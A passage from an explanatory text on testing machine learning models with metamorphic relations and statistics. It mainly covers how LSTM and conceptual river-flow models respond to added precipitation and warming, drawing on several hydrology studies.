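so the fall of 2 m³/s is about 1.55 standard errors. If extra rain had no effect on the model's average prediction, chance would produce a fall at least this large about 6% of the time. That is weak evidence of a violation. With 120 runs of each storm and the same averages, the figure would be about 0.1%, which is strong evidence.

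Repeated runs can also account for randomness in training. Rehman and Izurieta (2025), in *Testing convolutional neural network based deep learning systems*, tested two programs that learn to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays. They trained each program many times on the original images and many times on altered ones, such as slightly blurred copies, then compared the predictions for each test image. In their illustration, 5 of 30 models trained on the original images classify an image as normal, compared with 7 of 30 trained on the altered ones. A chi-square test comparing these counts gives a probability of about 0.52 that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, so there is no sign of a violation. If the second count were 13, the probability would be about 0.02. The full method exposed about 86% of the faults they planted in the code.

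Yoo emphasises that a statistical test cannot establish for certain whether a program is faulty. With too few runs, the test can miss a real violation. If a correct program should give the same average output for both inputs in a pair, testing 200 pairs at the usual 5% threshold will also produce about ten false alarms. The tester can use a stricter threshold or rerun the suspicious pairs with new random numbers.

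### How much a clean sample shows

Suppose a tester runs 300 independent pairs and finds no violations. If the true violation rate is p, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

A model that violates the relation on 1% of pairs has a 0.99^300 chance of passing all 300 tests, or about 4.9%. A model with a higher violation rate is even less likely to pass them all, so if there are no violations, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. In general, if n pairs produce no violations, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n, so showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 pairs.

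The bound applies only to the distribution of inputs that the tester sampled. Suppose a flood model gives the wrong response to every storm above 80 mm, but only one storm in 1,000 in the sample's source is that large. The overall violation rate is 0.1%, and the probability that 300 random storms include none of the large ones is

0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

The tester would probably find nothing wrong, even though the model fails in the storms that cause floods. Sampling only storms above 80 mm would reveal the fault with the first pair.

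The pairs must also be independent. If the 300 pairs come from sweeps of 30 steps on each of ten storms, neighbouring steps will usually give similar results. In the worst case, the sample is only as informative as ten independent pairs, which would put the rate below about 26%. The tester also can't calculate this kind of bound from a directed search that found nothing, because it did not draw its pairs independently.

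### A model that always predicts the same value

Most monotonic relations are non-strict, meaning they allow the output to stay the same. Sharma and Wehrheim define monotonicity this way, as does Wurm. A model that always predicts the same value therefore passes every such test, and even a formal proof would confirm that it is monotonic.

A model can satisfy the required relations and still predict poorly, as the Christchurch data show. About 58% of the sites did not spread, so a model that always predicts "no spreading" would be right about 58% of the time. It would satisfy the relation for shaking and Kumar's three other requirements, which forbid a prediction of spreading in certain low-risk conditions, such as deep groundwater. The five main models he trained were all more accurate, at 67% to 83%, but none satisfied all four requirements.

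An accuracy check rules out a model that always predicts the same river flow, because its NSE is at most 0, which is below any reasonable minimum score. But an accurate model can still ignore one of its inputs. In the invented river where temperature always matched PET, the model −2·T fits the record without using PET, so it passes both the accuracy check and the relation that higher PET never raises flow.

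To detect this problem, the tester needs to set a minimum response, for example that 10% more rain raises the peak by at least 2%. Setting a minimum takes more knowledge than specifying a direction, and a minimum that is right for most storms may be wrong for some. Dry soil can absorb all the extra rain from a small storm, so the peak may correctly stay the same. The tester can instead apply the minimum to the average response over many storms, or only to storms on wet soil. If nobody knows a suitable minimum, the tester can report how often the prediction barely changed, which will at least show whether the model is ignoring the input.

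### When the relation itself is doubtful

A failure is weaker evidence against a model when the tester is unsure of the relation. A short calculation with invented figures shows how much this matters. Imagine 1,000 tests, each with its own model and relation, where:

- 90% of the relations are valid, meaning that they are true and apply to the change
- 20% of the models respond wrongly to the input
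- with a valid relation, 80% of the faulty models fail and all the sound ones pass
- with an invalid relation, half of the models fail, whether they are faulty or not.

| | Faulty models that fail | Sound models that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 900 tests with valid relations | 144 | 0 |
| 100 tests with invalid relations | 10 | 40 |
| All tests | 154 | 40 |

Of the 194 models that fail, 154 (79%) are faulty. That share would be 100% if every relation were valid, but only 54% if 70% of them were, so nearly half of the failing models would have no fault.

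A failure should also make the tester less confident in the relation. Only 10% of the relations in this example are invalid, but they account for 50 of the 194 failures, or 26%. A pass lowers the probability of a fault from 20% to about 6%, since 46 of the 806 models that pass are faulty. The reduction would be smaller if the tests caught fewer of the faulty models.

Running more test pairs does not remove doubt about whether the relation is true. A correct model of a river fed by a melting glacier could violate the relation "warming does not raise flow" in every one of 1,000 pairs.

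## Rainfall and temperature tests of river-flow models

A model that predicted past floods accurately may still be wrong about a storm unlike any on record. Yang and Chui used metamorphic testing to judge individual predictions for such storms. Reichert and colleagues later used it to compare how different kinds of model respond to more rain and higher temperatures.

### Floods in Germany

Yang and Chui tested various machine learning models of flood magnitude in Germany. They counted predictions for a group of related inputs as consistent only if the predictions followed expected relations, such as more rain producing more runoff.

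To see how this helps a forecaster, suppose two models both predict a peak of 900 m³/s for a 100 mm storm, and the forecaster also runs them with slightly less and slightly more rain.

| Rain | 90 mm | 100 mm | 110 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (m³/s) | 820 | 900 | 985 |
| Model B (m³/s) | 910 | 900 | 870 |

The forecaster has a reason to distrust Model B's figure of 900 m³/s because that model's predictions are inconsistent. Model A's predictions are consistent, but all three could still be too high or too low.

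Yang and Chui were surprised to find no correlation between a model's accuracy and the consistency of its predictions. Accuracy therefore gave forecasters no reason to expect one of these models to be more consistent than another. Reichert and colleagues cite this finding but caution that the results may not always be so extreme. A correlation also depends on which models a study includes. For example, a model that always predicted the same flood would be inaccurate and would also break the rule that more rain produces more runoff.

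Yang and Chui also studied what affects the test result for a given input, including how similar the input is to the observed data. *Consistent with knowledge or consistent with observation* (2021), a conference abstract about similar tests on German floods, reports that when the inputs differed from the observations, many models often failed to predict higher peaks for more precipitation. It also reports no correlation between accuracy and physical plausibility.

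Forecasters most need to find failures on plausible inputs that are far from the observed data, because they can check predictions for ordinary storms against gauge readings.

### Three models of American rivers

Reichert and colleagues used CAMELS, a public dataset of weather, river flow and catchment properties for 671 basins in the United States. They trained one LSTM on all the basins. Its inputs were daily weather and catchment attributes, such as average elevation, which help the network learn how different basins respond. They also calibrated two conceptual models, GR4neige and HBV, separately for each basin. They could not do this for three basins because the input data were incomplete, which left 668.

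The conceptual models contain equations that largely determine how they respond to warming. In GR4neige, some of the rain left after evaporation enters a soil store, and the rest moves on towards the river. With the default setting, the share that moves on is

(S / x₁)²

where S is the amount of water in the store and x₁ is its capacity. When the store is 80% full, 64% of this rain moves on. When it is 70% full, only 49% does. Higher PET dries out the store between storms, so less of the next storm's rain reaches the river. If warming raises PET, it therefore lowers the flow in a basin without snow.

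GR4neige also uses temperature to divide precipitation into rain and snow. On a day when the temperature ranges from −2 °C to 6 °C, a quarter of the range is below freezing, so the model treats a quarter of the precipitation as snow. After 1 °C of warming, the range is −1 °C to 7 °C and the snow share falls to an eighth. The LSTM has no such equations, so it must learn the effects of evaporation and snow from the data.

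The researchers fitted the models to the 15 years from October 1980 and validated them on the following 15 years. The LSTM was the most accurate in both periods. Reichert and colleagues give these median NSE values for the validation years:

| Model | 668 basins | 12 basins chosen for testing |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| GR4neige | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| HBV | 0.60 | 0.81 |

They ran the metamorphic tests on only 12 basins: four warm lowland basins, four very high, cold ones, and four in between. They chose basins where all three models had an NSE above 0.8 in the calibration years, to study how the models respond to changed inputs rather than what causes a poor fit.

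Each test changed one input throughout the record. The researchers defined the model's responses as

ΔQ_P = Q(1.1·P, T) − Q(P, T)

ΔQ_T = Q(P, T + 1 °C) − Q(P, T)

where Q is the predicted daily flow, P the precipitation and T the temperature. They multiplied the precipitation instead of adding a fixed amount, because adding rain to every day would have eliminated dry weather.

### Expected responses

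The expected responses follow from the same causal paths as in the river-basin graph, where temperature affects flow through evaporation and snow.

| Basin | 10% more precipitation | 1 °C warmer |
|---|---|---|
| Warm lowland | More flow, especially during storms | Less flow, especially in summer |
| Very high and cold | More flow, especially during snowmelt | More flow from autumn until the spring melt, then less because the melt ends earlier |
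| Intermediate | More flow | The cold-basin pattern in winter and spring, and the lowland pattern in summer |

Floods travel faster in deeper water, so extra rain can briefly lower the flow as a flood recedes, and warming can briefly raise it. For example, if warming reduces a peak from 100 to 92 m³/s and delays it slightly, the flow an hour after the original peak might be 63 m³/s instead of 60. Reichert and colleagues allowed for these exceptions when they judged the results.

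Historical records do little to directly confirm the expected pattern for warming in snowy basins, because most regions that have warmed have also had more precipitation, which raises the flow. The researchers cite some cases, particularly in northern Asia, where temperature and runoff both increased without a significant trend in precipitation. They suggest changes in snow cover and vegetation may explain this.

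### Four outcome classes

A simple metamorphic test compares one model with the expected response. Reichert and colleagues recommend what they call extended metamorphic testing, which also compares different models with one another and checks whether the responses depend on how the researchers trained them. They divide the possible outcomes into four classes:

| Class | Do the models respond as expected? | Do the models agree? | Interpretation |
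|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | The predictions deserve more trust |
| B | Yes, in direction | Not on the size of the response | The test cannot show which size is right |
| C | Some do and some do not | No | Some models need a different structure or different training |
| D | No | Yes | The models share a fault, or the experts are wrong |

Class D is the hardest to interpret. The researchers advise looking both for a physical process that the experts overlooked and for a weakness common to all the models. None of their tests fell into Class D.

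The definitions describe a group of models, but the researchers graded each model separately, so two models can receive different grades in the same test.

### Results by basin type

In the lowland basins, all three models responded to extra precipitation as expected. Their predicted increases were also similar in size, so each model received an A.

The LSTM's main failure was in the warming test. Both conceptual models predicted less flow in the lowland basins, apart from brief rises when a flood peak shifted, but the LSTM often predicted more flow, particularly during floods. Reichert and colleagues consider these increases implausible because warming increases evaporation and the test adds no precipitation. They gave the conceptual models an A and the LSTM a C.

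This failure did not show up in the accuracy scores. In the researchers' main example, a lowland basin where almost no precipitation falls as snow, the LSTM's NSE in the validation years was 0.88, slightly better than GR4neige's 0.86 and HBV's 0.85.

In the very high basins, about 70% of the precipitation falls as snow. When the researchers raised the temperature, all the models predicted the expected rise in flow followed by a fall, but the LSTM's rise tended to start later and its fall to end earlier. The LSTM's responses to warming and extra precipitation were also smaller and smoother than those of the conceptual models. All three models received a B. A directional relation cannot show whether the LSTM responds too weakly or the conceptual models too strongly.

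The intermediate basins also received a B. In the example shown, the three models responded similarly from October to March, and then the LSTM's responses became smaller and smoother than those of the other two.

The journal reviewed the paper in public, and Reichert and colleagues replied to two referees and to Scott Steinschneider, a hydrologist who had already run larger warming experiments. One referee asked for a summary to replace dozens of separate plots. The researchers added a score for how strongly two models disagree about the direction of a response. They took the difference between the two responses on each day, counted it as zero if both had the same sign, and left out periods with responses below 0.1 mm a day. They then squared the differences, averaged them and took the square root. For example, if two models respond in opposite directions on one day in four, and their responses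 on that day differ by 1.2 mm, the score is

√(1.2² / 4) = 0.6 mm a day

Reichert and colleagues give these scores for warming, averaged over the four basins of each type:

| Basins | GR4neige and HBV | GR4neige and LSTM | LSTM's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm lowland | 0.20 | 0.79 | C |
| Intermediate | 0.17 | 0.85 | B |
| Very high and cold | 0.16 | 0.37 | B |

For comparison, the average flow in the four lowland basins ranges from 1.1 to 4.7 mm a day. Squaring the differences gives extra weight to floods, when the responses are largest.

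The LSTM disagreed with GR4neige about as much in the intermediate basins as in the lowland ones, so its B there seems too high. The researchers acknowledge a problem in the intermediate basins but find it difficult to interpret, because warming should raise the flow in some months and lower it in others. If two models predict this pattern but one predicts the change from rise to fall two weeks later, their predictions will go in opposite directions for those two weeks. The score does not separate this difference in timing from a response that is wrong all year. The snow-free lowlands have no seasonal change of direction, so this ambiguity does not arise there.

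For extra precipitation, the scores were zero in the lowland basins and no higher than 0.13 elsewhere, so the LSTM's problem with direction was largely limited to temperature.

### Retraining the LSTM

To find out why the LSTM failed in the lowlands, Reichert and colleagues trained four more versions. One used all 671 basins but fewer catchment attributes, and the other three used only basins below a certain average elevation. The table shows how strongly each version's predictions disagreed with GR4neige's on the direction of the warming response in the four lowland test basins.

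| Training data | Disagreement (mm a day) | Grade for warming |
|---|---|---|
| All 671 basins | 0.79 | C |
| All 671 basins, fewer attributes | 0.68 | C |
| 515 basins below 1,000 m | 0.51 | C |
| 361 basins below 500 m | 0.46 | C |
| 211 basins below 300 m | 0.23 | A |

The version trained below 300 m mostly predicted less flow after warming, as expected. Its score of 0.23 is close to the 0.20 between the two conceptual models. All five versions fitted the observed flows very well, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

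The LSTM may have failed because it used elevation as a substitute for temperature, or because the changed weather contradicted attributes that the researchers had left unchanged, such as the share of precipitation that falls as snow. The version with fewer attributes tested both explanations. Removing these attributes reduced the disagreement only slightly, so neither explanation accounts for most of the failure.

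An unlucky training run was another possible explanation, because training a neural network can end at any of many local minima, which are settings that no small adjustment would improve. The researchers therefore trained each of the three elevation-limited versions with five random seeds. The copies trained on basins below 1,000 m mostly predicted more flow after warming, while those trained on basins below 300 m mostly predicted less, so a single bad run can't explain the pattern. However, they list only one version trained on all 671 basins with the full set of attributes, without repeated seeds, so they did not measure how much chance affected the original LSTM.

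One referee suggested avoiding local minima by using a different loss function, the measure of error that training minimises. The researchers replied that changing the loss function would not remove the minima, because they come from the structure of the network.

The remaining explanation is the choice of training basins. In mountain basins, warm weather melts snow and raises the flow. An LSTM trained on mountains and lowlands together may partly apply this pattern to lowland rivers, where it is wrong. This would explain why the disagreement shrank as the researchers removed higher basins, but they did not test the mechanism directly. Removing those basins also reduced the training set from 671 basins to 211. Training a version on 211 basins from all elevations would help show which of these changes mattered.

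One of the four lowland test basins has an average elevation of 309 m, just outside the group below 300 m. The researchers report similar results in all four basins, so the improved response does not seem to require training on the test basin's own record.

Adding the higher basins to the training set worsened the model's predicted response to warming in the lowland basins, even though the fit did not worsen. This challenges the common assumption that more training data always improves a machine learning model. Removing too many basins can also worsen the fit. In their reply to a referee, the researchers reported that reducing the training set from 211 basins to 99 lowered the validation NSE in one lowland basin from 0.86 to 0.30.

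As a compromise, the same referee proposed training the network on all the basins first, then continuing to train it on only the lowland ones. The researchers agreed that such strategies can be highly effective but wanted to test a standard LSTM. They consider hybrid models, which combine neural networks with physical or conceptual equations, more promising than adding ever more varied basins.

### Could the experts be wrong?

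The test may favour the conceptual models, because hydrologists used similar knowledge to build them and to decide what the correct response should be. If that knowledge is wrong, the models and the expected response may share the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

The LSTM might also have learned something the conceptual models leave out. A warmer climate can change a basin's vegetation and soil, but a conceptual model keeps its calibrated parameters. The LSTM has data from basins in many climates, so it could in principle learn how a basin changes as it warms. Reichert and colleagues raise both points themselves and accept that expert judgement is partly subjective.

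They reply that the LSTM's response depends on its training data, which is a problem whatever the experts believe. For the same river and the same warming, one version predicts more flow and another less, although both fit the record well. Suppose the first predicts a rise of 0.6 mm on one day and the second a fall of 0.4 mm. The two responses differ by 1 mm, so at least one must be wrong by 0.5 mm or more, whatever the true response is.

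The reply shows that a good fit does not make an LSTM's response to warming reliable, but it does not show which version is wrong. The researchers think the experts are unlikely to be wrong because the version trained below 300 m mostly agrees with the response they expected. One could object that this version was trained on fewer climates than the original LSTM and so learned less about how basins change.

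The water balance provides a stronger reason to trust the experts here. Over several years, the water stored in a basin usually changes little, so

flow ≈ precipitation − evaporation

where evaporation includes the water used by plants. The test leaves precipitation unchanged. If warming raises the total flow over such a period, evaporation must therefore fall. This could happen if much of the vegetation died, but 1 °C of warming is unlikely to have such a large effect in all four lowland basins. The argument applies to the total flow and not to every day, since a single flood can shift in time.

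The objection is more serious for the size of the response. The water balance does not determine how much flow a particular river should lose after 1 °C of warming, and the conceptual models could all overestimate the loss. The researchers therefore do not treat the LSTM's smaller responses in the mountains as errors.

### Limits of the sample

Twelve basins are too few to estimate how often LSTMs respond wrongly to warming across the United States. Reichert and colleagues did not intend the sample to be representative, and few basins met their requirements. They found consistent patterns within each group of four basins, in years from both the calibration and validation periods. But the original LSTM is a single trained network, so its failures in the four lowland basins are not four independent pieces of evidence about how such networks behave.

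The requirement of a good fit makes the LSTM's failure more striking, because the model failed in basins where it predicts the observed flow well. The requirement may also favour the conceptual models. The basins where they fit well are probably the ones that behave most like their equations, and the experts' expectations may be less reliable in the basins the researchers left out.

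## Warming tests and the confusion of temperature with evaporation

Reichert and colleagues tested only 12 basins. Wi and Steinschneider ran warming tests on hundreds of basins in two studies. The 2022 study checked the direction of the response, and the 2024 study also checked its size.

### Warming in California and across the United States

For the 2022 study, the researchers trained an LSTM on 15 basins that drain into California's Central Valley and calibrated three conventional hydrological models for comparison. The LSTM was the most accurate in the test years, with an average NSE of 0.86, against 0.79 for the best conventional model. The researchers then raised the temperature by 1, 2, 3 and 4 °C, left precipitation unchanged and calculated the runoff ratio at each step:

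runoff ratio = total flow / total precipitation

Warming increases evaporation, so the ratio should never rise from one step to the next. The relation applies to these basins because glaciers and permanent snow cover at most 0.12% of their area.

All three conventional models satisfied the relation in every basin, but the LSTM violated it in six of the 15. On the Feather River, the conventional models predicted that each degree of warming would lower the annual flow by 16 to 26 mm, while the LSTM predicted slightly more flow at every level of warming. The LSTM did predict the expected seasonal change, with more flow in winter and less in summer, so checking only the seasonal pattern would not have revealed the violation.

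The extra flow would be real if earlier snowmelt added more water to the river than the increased evaporation removed, but Wi and Steinschneider consider this highly unlikely. Plants use little water in winter, so more of the snow might reach the river if it melted in February instead of June. However, studies of measured flows in the United States link warming to less runoff from the same precipitation. Bare ground also absorbs more sunlight than snow does, which increases evaporation further.

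The researchers repeated the test with an LSTM trained on 531 basins across the United States. Predicted flow rose with warming in 27 of them, or about 5%, compared with 40% of the California basins. All 27 are in the West, mostly in snowy mountains. In nine of them, glaciers or permanent snow cover more than 1% of the area, so the rise may be correct for a time. But some of the others, in southern California and Arizona, have little or no snow, and the researchers could think of no physical cause for the rise.

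Giving the California LSTM more hydrological information did not reliably help. One version was trained to predict evaporation and soil moisture as well as flow, with a conventional model's simulations as the targets. It correctly predicted more evaporation after warming, but it violated the flow relation in more basins than the original LSTM did. Its design did not force the predicted flow and evaporation to add up to the available water. Another version took simulated evaporation as an input. The violations disappeared when the evaporation came from one of the three conventional models, but became more common with either of the other two.

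### Two formulas for evaporation

To test the size of the loss without knowing the correct figure, Wi and Steinschneider (2024) used two formulas for PET that nearly agree in today's climate but differ in a warmer one.

The Hamon formula depends only on temperature and day length:

PET = 1.2 × 29.8 × H × e / (T + 273.2)

where H is the hours of daylight, T is the temperature in °C and e is the saturation vapour pressure, a measure of how much water vapour the air can hold at that temperature. The Priestley–Taylor formula starts from the energy available for evaporation:

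PET = 1.1 × (R / λ) × Δ / (Δ + γ)

where R is the net radiation reaching the surface, λ is the energy needed to evaporate a given amount of water, Δ is how steeply e rises with temperature and γ is roughly constant. Here temperature acts mainly through the last fraction.

Suppose a day at 10 °C warms to 14 °C. The saturation vapour pressure rises from about 1.23 to 1.60 kilopascals, which raises Hamon PET by about 28%. In the Priestley–Taylor formula, the last fraction rises only from about 0.55 to 0.61, so PET rises by about 10% if the net radiation stays the same. Wi and Steinschneider cite several studies that found that temperature-based formulas exaggerate the drying effect of warming. These formulas work well for the past because warm seasons are also sunny, but that link weakens as the climate warms.

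The two versions of PET were hard to tell apart in the historical record. The researchers set the coefficients of 1.2 and 1.1 so that the long-term averages nearly matched, and both versions correlated strongly with daily temperature (0.94 for Hamon and 0.83 for Priestley–Taylor). But after 4 °C of warming, Hamon PET was about 16% higher than Priestley–Taylor PET.

The test assumes that, for the same warming, a river will lose less water if PET rises less. A model that bases its water losses on PET will satisfy this relation, but one that bases them on temperature will predict much the same loss with either PET formula.

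### Results for the Great Lakes

Wi and Steinschneider applied the test to models of 212 basins around the Great Lakes and the Ottawa River. They trained every model twice, once with each PET formula. They then raised the temperature by 4 °C and recalculated PET, leaving precipitation and incoming sunlight unchanged.

Three of the models were conceptual and three were neural networks. The first network was a standard LSTM with temperature and PET among its inputs. The second, MC-LSTM, conserves mass, so all the precipitation must stay in storage, flow into the river or leave through a special cell for losses. It can send any amount of water to that cell. The third, MC-LSTM-PET, limits the losses to PET. If it assigns 5 mm to losses on a day when PET is 3 mm, the other 2 mm go back to the river.

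The table shows the median fall in average flow across the 141 basins used for training.

| Model | With Hamon PET | With Priestley–Taylor PET |
|---|---|---|
| Three conceptual models | 17–25% | 6–9% |
| LSTM | Within the same range | 20% |
| MC-LSTM | Tends to be less than the conceptual models | More than the conceptual models |
| MC-LSTM-PET | Close to the conceptual models | Close to the conceptual models |

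Every model's median loss was in the expected direction, so all of them would have passed a directional test on the medians. The LSTM's losses were nearly the same with both PET formulas, even though PET rose much less with one of them. The LSTM behaved much like the invented model −2·T, which fitted the record by using temperature in place of PET.

The conceptual models were bound to do well in this test because they calculate evaporation from PET. Their results show how large a difference to expect, but they are not independent evidence that the relation is true. The criticism of the LSTM relies on the premise that a smaller rise in PET should cause a smaller loss, which is hard to dispute. The further claim that a 20% loss is too large also depends on the Priestley–Taylor figures being closer to the truth. The researchers assume they are, based on earlier work.

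The LSTM's accuracy did not reveal a problem. The researchers scored the models by the Kling–Gupta efficiency (KGE), which combines errors in timing, average and variability and is 1 for a perfect fit. In basins left out of training, all three networks had a median KGE above 0.71. The conceptual models, which had to use parameters from nearby basins, scored 0.54 to 0.58. The choice of PET formula made little difference to any model's score.

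Conserving mass was not enough to correct the response, because MC-LSTM could still remove too much water through its loss cell. The researchers compared the water in that cell with estimates of actual evaporation based partly on satellite data. MC-LSTM had a median KGE of only 0.53 to 0.57 for evaporation, whereas MC-LSTM-PET did about as well as the best conceptual models, at around 0.8. Some of this agreement is expected, since the evaporation estimates also use Priestley–Taylor PET. MC-LSTM-PET's limit on losses also assumes that water leaves a basin only by evaporation, which would be wrong where people pump it out or it drains to a neighbouring basin.

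The test is less informative about floods and the seasonal timing of flow. Compared with the networks, the conceptual models predicted larger falls in high flows and a shift towards earlier flow that was about a week greater. Wi and Steinschneider had no comparable way to decide which predictions were right.

### Warmer basins are also sunnier

The Great Lakes LSTM may have overestimated the losses because it was trained on too few warm basins. To check this, Wi and Steinschneider raised the input temperatures for the 29 Great Lakes basins covered by the national LSTM, which was trained on rivers as far south as 26° N. The median predicted loss was even larger, at about 25%. This network's inputs include temperature, sunlight and vapour pressure, which largely determine PET, but not PET itself.

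To find the source of the excessive loss, the researchers compared pairs of American basins whose average precipitation differed by no more than 1%. They then looked at how the two basins in a pair differed when one was 4 °C warmer.

| | Difference |
|---|---|
| Flow in the warmer basin | About 20% lower |
| PET in the warmer basin | About 20% higher |
| Sunlight in the warmer basin | About 9% higher |
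| Rise in PET if one basin warms by 4 °C and sunlight stays the same | 9–14% |

A warmer basin has less flow partly because it gets more sun. A basin that warms in place gets the extra heat without the extra sun, so its PET should rise only about half to two-thirds as much as the comparison between basins implies. The national LSTM's 25% loss of flow is close to the difference between basins, which suggests that the model applied the combined effect of warmth and sunlight to a change in warmth alone.

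The network received sunlight data for every day, but the effects of temperature and sunlight were hard to separate because the two rose and fell together, both between basins and from day to day. Adding more basins does not solve this problem if the warmer ones are nearly always sunnier too.

The national LSTM is not exactly comparable with the Great Lakes models because it used different weather data and inputs. But both networks predicted much larger losses than the conceptual models with Priestley–Taylor PET, so the fault does not seem to come from one dataset or one choice of inputs.

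### Responses to a single warm day

Raising the temperature for a whole record shows the combined effect of many warm days, whereas an impulse response shows how a brief change in one input affects the output that day and on each day after. Bayati, Ameli and Razavi (2026), in *Interrogating the Functional Realism of Deep Learning Rainfall–Runoff Models*, extracted such responses from an LSTM for 672 North American basins where the model predicted flow well. Their method isolates impulses in precipitation, temperature and PET, and allows the response to vary with the size and timing of the impulse and with the delay after it.

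In a simple case, a tester could obtain an impulse response by running a model twice, with one day 1 °C warmer in the second run, and subtracting the first set of flows from the second. These invented results are for a basin without snow:

| Days after the warm day | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in flow (m³/s) | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

Warming adds no water to this basin, so the flow should not rise on any of the five days. The model predicts a rise on the first two, which violates the relation. If the model is linear, making every day 1 °C warmer changes each day's flow by the sum of the five effects, which is −0.2 m³/s. A test of sustained warming would then show the expected fall in flow and miss the fault.

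Bayati and colleagues found this kind of short-term error in over 70% of rain-dominated basins, where a brief rise in temperature increased the simulated flow and made water reach the river faster, even without rainfall. Some of these increases may be correct, because many rain-dominated basins still get some snow that a warm day can melt. In snow-dominated basins, the LSTM often used potential evapotranspiration (PET) as a proxy for snowmelt, so it linked higher PET with more flow. PET and snowmelt both increase in spring, which would explain the association.

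These results can be consistent with those from the Great Lakes, where the LSTM predicted too large a loss of flow. A model can predict higher flow for a day or two after a warm spell and still predict too little flow over many years. LSTMs trained on different basins may also make different errors.

Bayati and colleagues propose several plausible causes:

- **Seasonal confounding:** temperature, PET, snowmelt and rainfall all follow the seasons, so the network may credit one with the effect of another.
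- **Mixed training data:** the network may carry behaviour over from snowy basins to rainy ones, as Reichert and colleagues' lowland results also suggest.
- **Simplicity bias:** training may favour a simple association that predicts well over the more complicated process behind it.
- **Missing inputs or processes:** the network may use temperature to stand in for something that nobody gave it, such as soil wetness.

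They suggest changing how the network handles its inputs, accounting for basin type during training, and making targeted adjustments to the model. Their findings do not show how much each cause contributes. Retraining the same network only on rain-dominated basins, for example, would help separate the effect of mixed data from the other causes.

### Comparing responses with observations

All the warming tests so far depend on what hydrologists expect. Kirchner (2026), in *Assessing behavior and performance of deep learning models using dynamic fingerprints*, takes the expected response from measurements instead. He uses a statistical method called Ensemble Rainfall-Runoff Analysis to estimate how measured flow responds to precipitation, then applies it to the flow simulated by an LSTM and compares the two responses. The estimated response can vary with how hard it rains and how wet the ground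 already is, so the comparison can show, for example, that a model with a good overall score reacts too slowly to heavy rain on wet soil.

The comparison doesn't rely on an expert's judgement of the right response, but it can only cover conditions in the record. It may also miss a causal error if a confounder affects both estimates in the same way. In the invented monsoon river, for example, the model with the wrong causal sign reproduces the measured link between warmth and flow, so a simple comparison would find perfect agreement. The problem is less serious for precipitation, which affects flow more strongly and directly than temperature does.

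Another check is to train a model on one climate and test it on another, which hydrologists call a differential split-sample test. In *Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate conditions*, Bohl, Wood and colleagues (2026) did this for 918 basins in Central Europe. They compared an LSTM, the conceptual model HBV, and a hybrid in which an LSTM sets HBV's parameters. They trained the models on 1960 to 1990 and tested them on 2000 to 2023, when the typical basin was 1.4 °C warmer. They also tested them on each basin's five warmest years, which were typically 2.0 °C warmer than the training period.

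The table gives the median NSE in basins that the researchers left out of training.

| Model | 1960–1990 | 2000–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Hybrid | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| HBV | 0.56 | 0.54 |

The LSTM's score fell the most but remained the highest. Its error is clearer in the change in average flow. Measured average flow was 4.6% to 9.4% lower than in the training period, depending on which set of warmer years the researchers used, whereas the LSTM predicted falls of 8.5% to 12.6%. It also overstated the fall in high flows. The hybrid and HBV both matched the measured changes well.

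This is the best support from real rivers for the idea that LSTMs exaggerate the loss of water in a warmer climate. Bohl and colleagues attribute the excess mainly to the LSTM's response to temperature. Unlike a metamorphic test, the test cannot isolate that response, because precipitation and other conditions also changed between the periods.

HBV's advantage also depends on where its parameters come from. The HBV results in the table use parameters from similar basins. When the researchers calibrated HBV on each basin's own record, it was more accurate, but its KGE fell by 0.05 in the warmer period, as much as the LSTM's. In snowy basins, all the models lost similar amounts of accuracy.

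Behfar, Booij and Nourani (2024), in *Assessing rainfall-runoff models for climate change*, also found that conceptual models did better than a classic neural network and a deep learning model when the training and test periods had contrasting conditions. But doing well in such a test does not guarantee a correct response to further warming. In their California study, Wi and Steinschneider retrained their LSTM on the 15 coldest years and tested it on the 10 warmest. The average NSE was still 0.79, although the original LSTM had predicted more flow after warming in six of the same 15 basins. Temperature, sunlight and season usually stay linked in the warm years of a record, so a model that relies on those links can still score well.

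### The case for LSTMs in climate studies

Martel, Brissette and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the adequacy of traditional hydrological models for climate change impact studies*, reach a more favourable conclusion about LSTMs. They tested four conceptual models and two LSTMs on 148 basins in northeastern North America. They trained the regional LSTM on these basins and the continental LSTM, which had the same structure and inputs, on these basins plus 1,000 others, most of them warmer. The continental LSTM was the most accurate, with a median NSE of 0.76, compared with 0.71 for the regional LSTM and 0.63 for the best conceptual model.

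The researchers argue that a model trained on warmer basins has training data that include conditions like those the northern basins will face. It can therefore interpolate between known climates, whereas a conceptual model calibrated on one basin must extrapolate. The researchers tested this argument in two ways.

The first was to calculate how strongly flow responds to precipitation, a quantity called elasticity:

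elasticity = % change in flow / % change in precipitation

When the researchers raised precipitation by 20%, the continental LSTM predicted a median rise in flow of 31.1%, an elasticity of about 1.55. The conceptual model GR4J predicted a median rise of 35.5%, an elasticity of 1.77. Earlier researchers had estimated elasticities from measurements in 20 basins in the region, and 75% of their estimates were below 1.5. The continental LSTM's elasticity was below 1.5 in 37% of basins and the regional LSTM's in 48%, compared with only 7% to 23% for the three best conceptual models. The LSTMs' responses to precipitation therefore look more realistic than the conceptual models', though estimates of elasticity vary with the method. This agrees with Reichert and colleagues' finding that an LSTM's main weakness is its response to temperature rather than rain.

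For the second check, Martel and colleagues used 22 climate models to project each basin's climate at the end of the century. For each projection, they picked the ten of the 1,000 extra basins whose present climate was most similar, and compared the measured flow there with the flow each hydrological model predicted for the future. The continental LSTM's predictions were closest on average, followed by the regional LSTM's. The differences were small but statistically significant.

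This check favours the continental LSTM, because the ten matching basins came from its own training data. The regional LSTM had no such advantage and still did better than the conceptual models, so the advantage cannot explain the whole result. More seriously, the check assumes that a basin will behave after warming like a warmer basin elsewhere. This can mislead because the warmer basin usually gets more sun as well, as Wi and Steinschneider's paired basins show. A model that makes the same mistake could even score better, because warmth and sun also go together in the basins used to judge it. Martel and colleagues matched basins by temperature, precipitation and area, but not by sunlight.

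Their warming tests are also hard to interpret, because all four conceptual models used temperature-based PET. One of them, HSAMI, calculates it as

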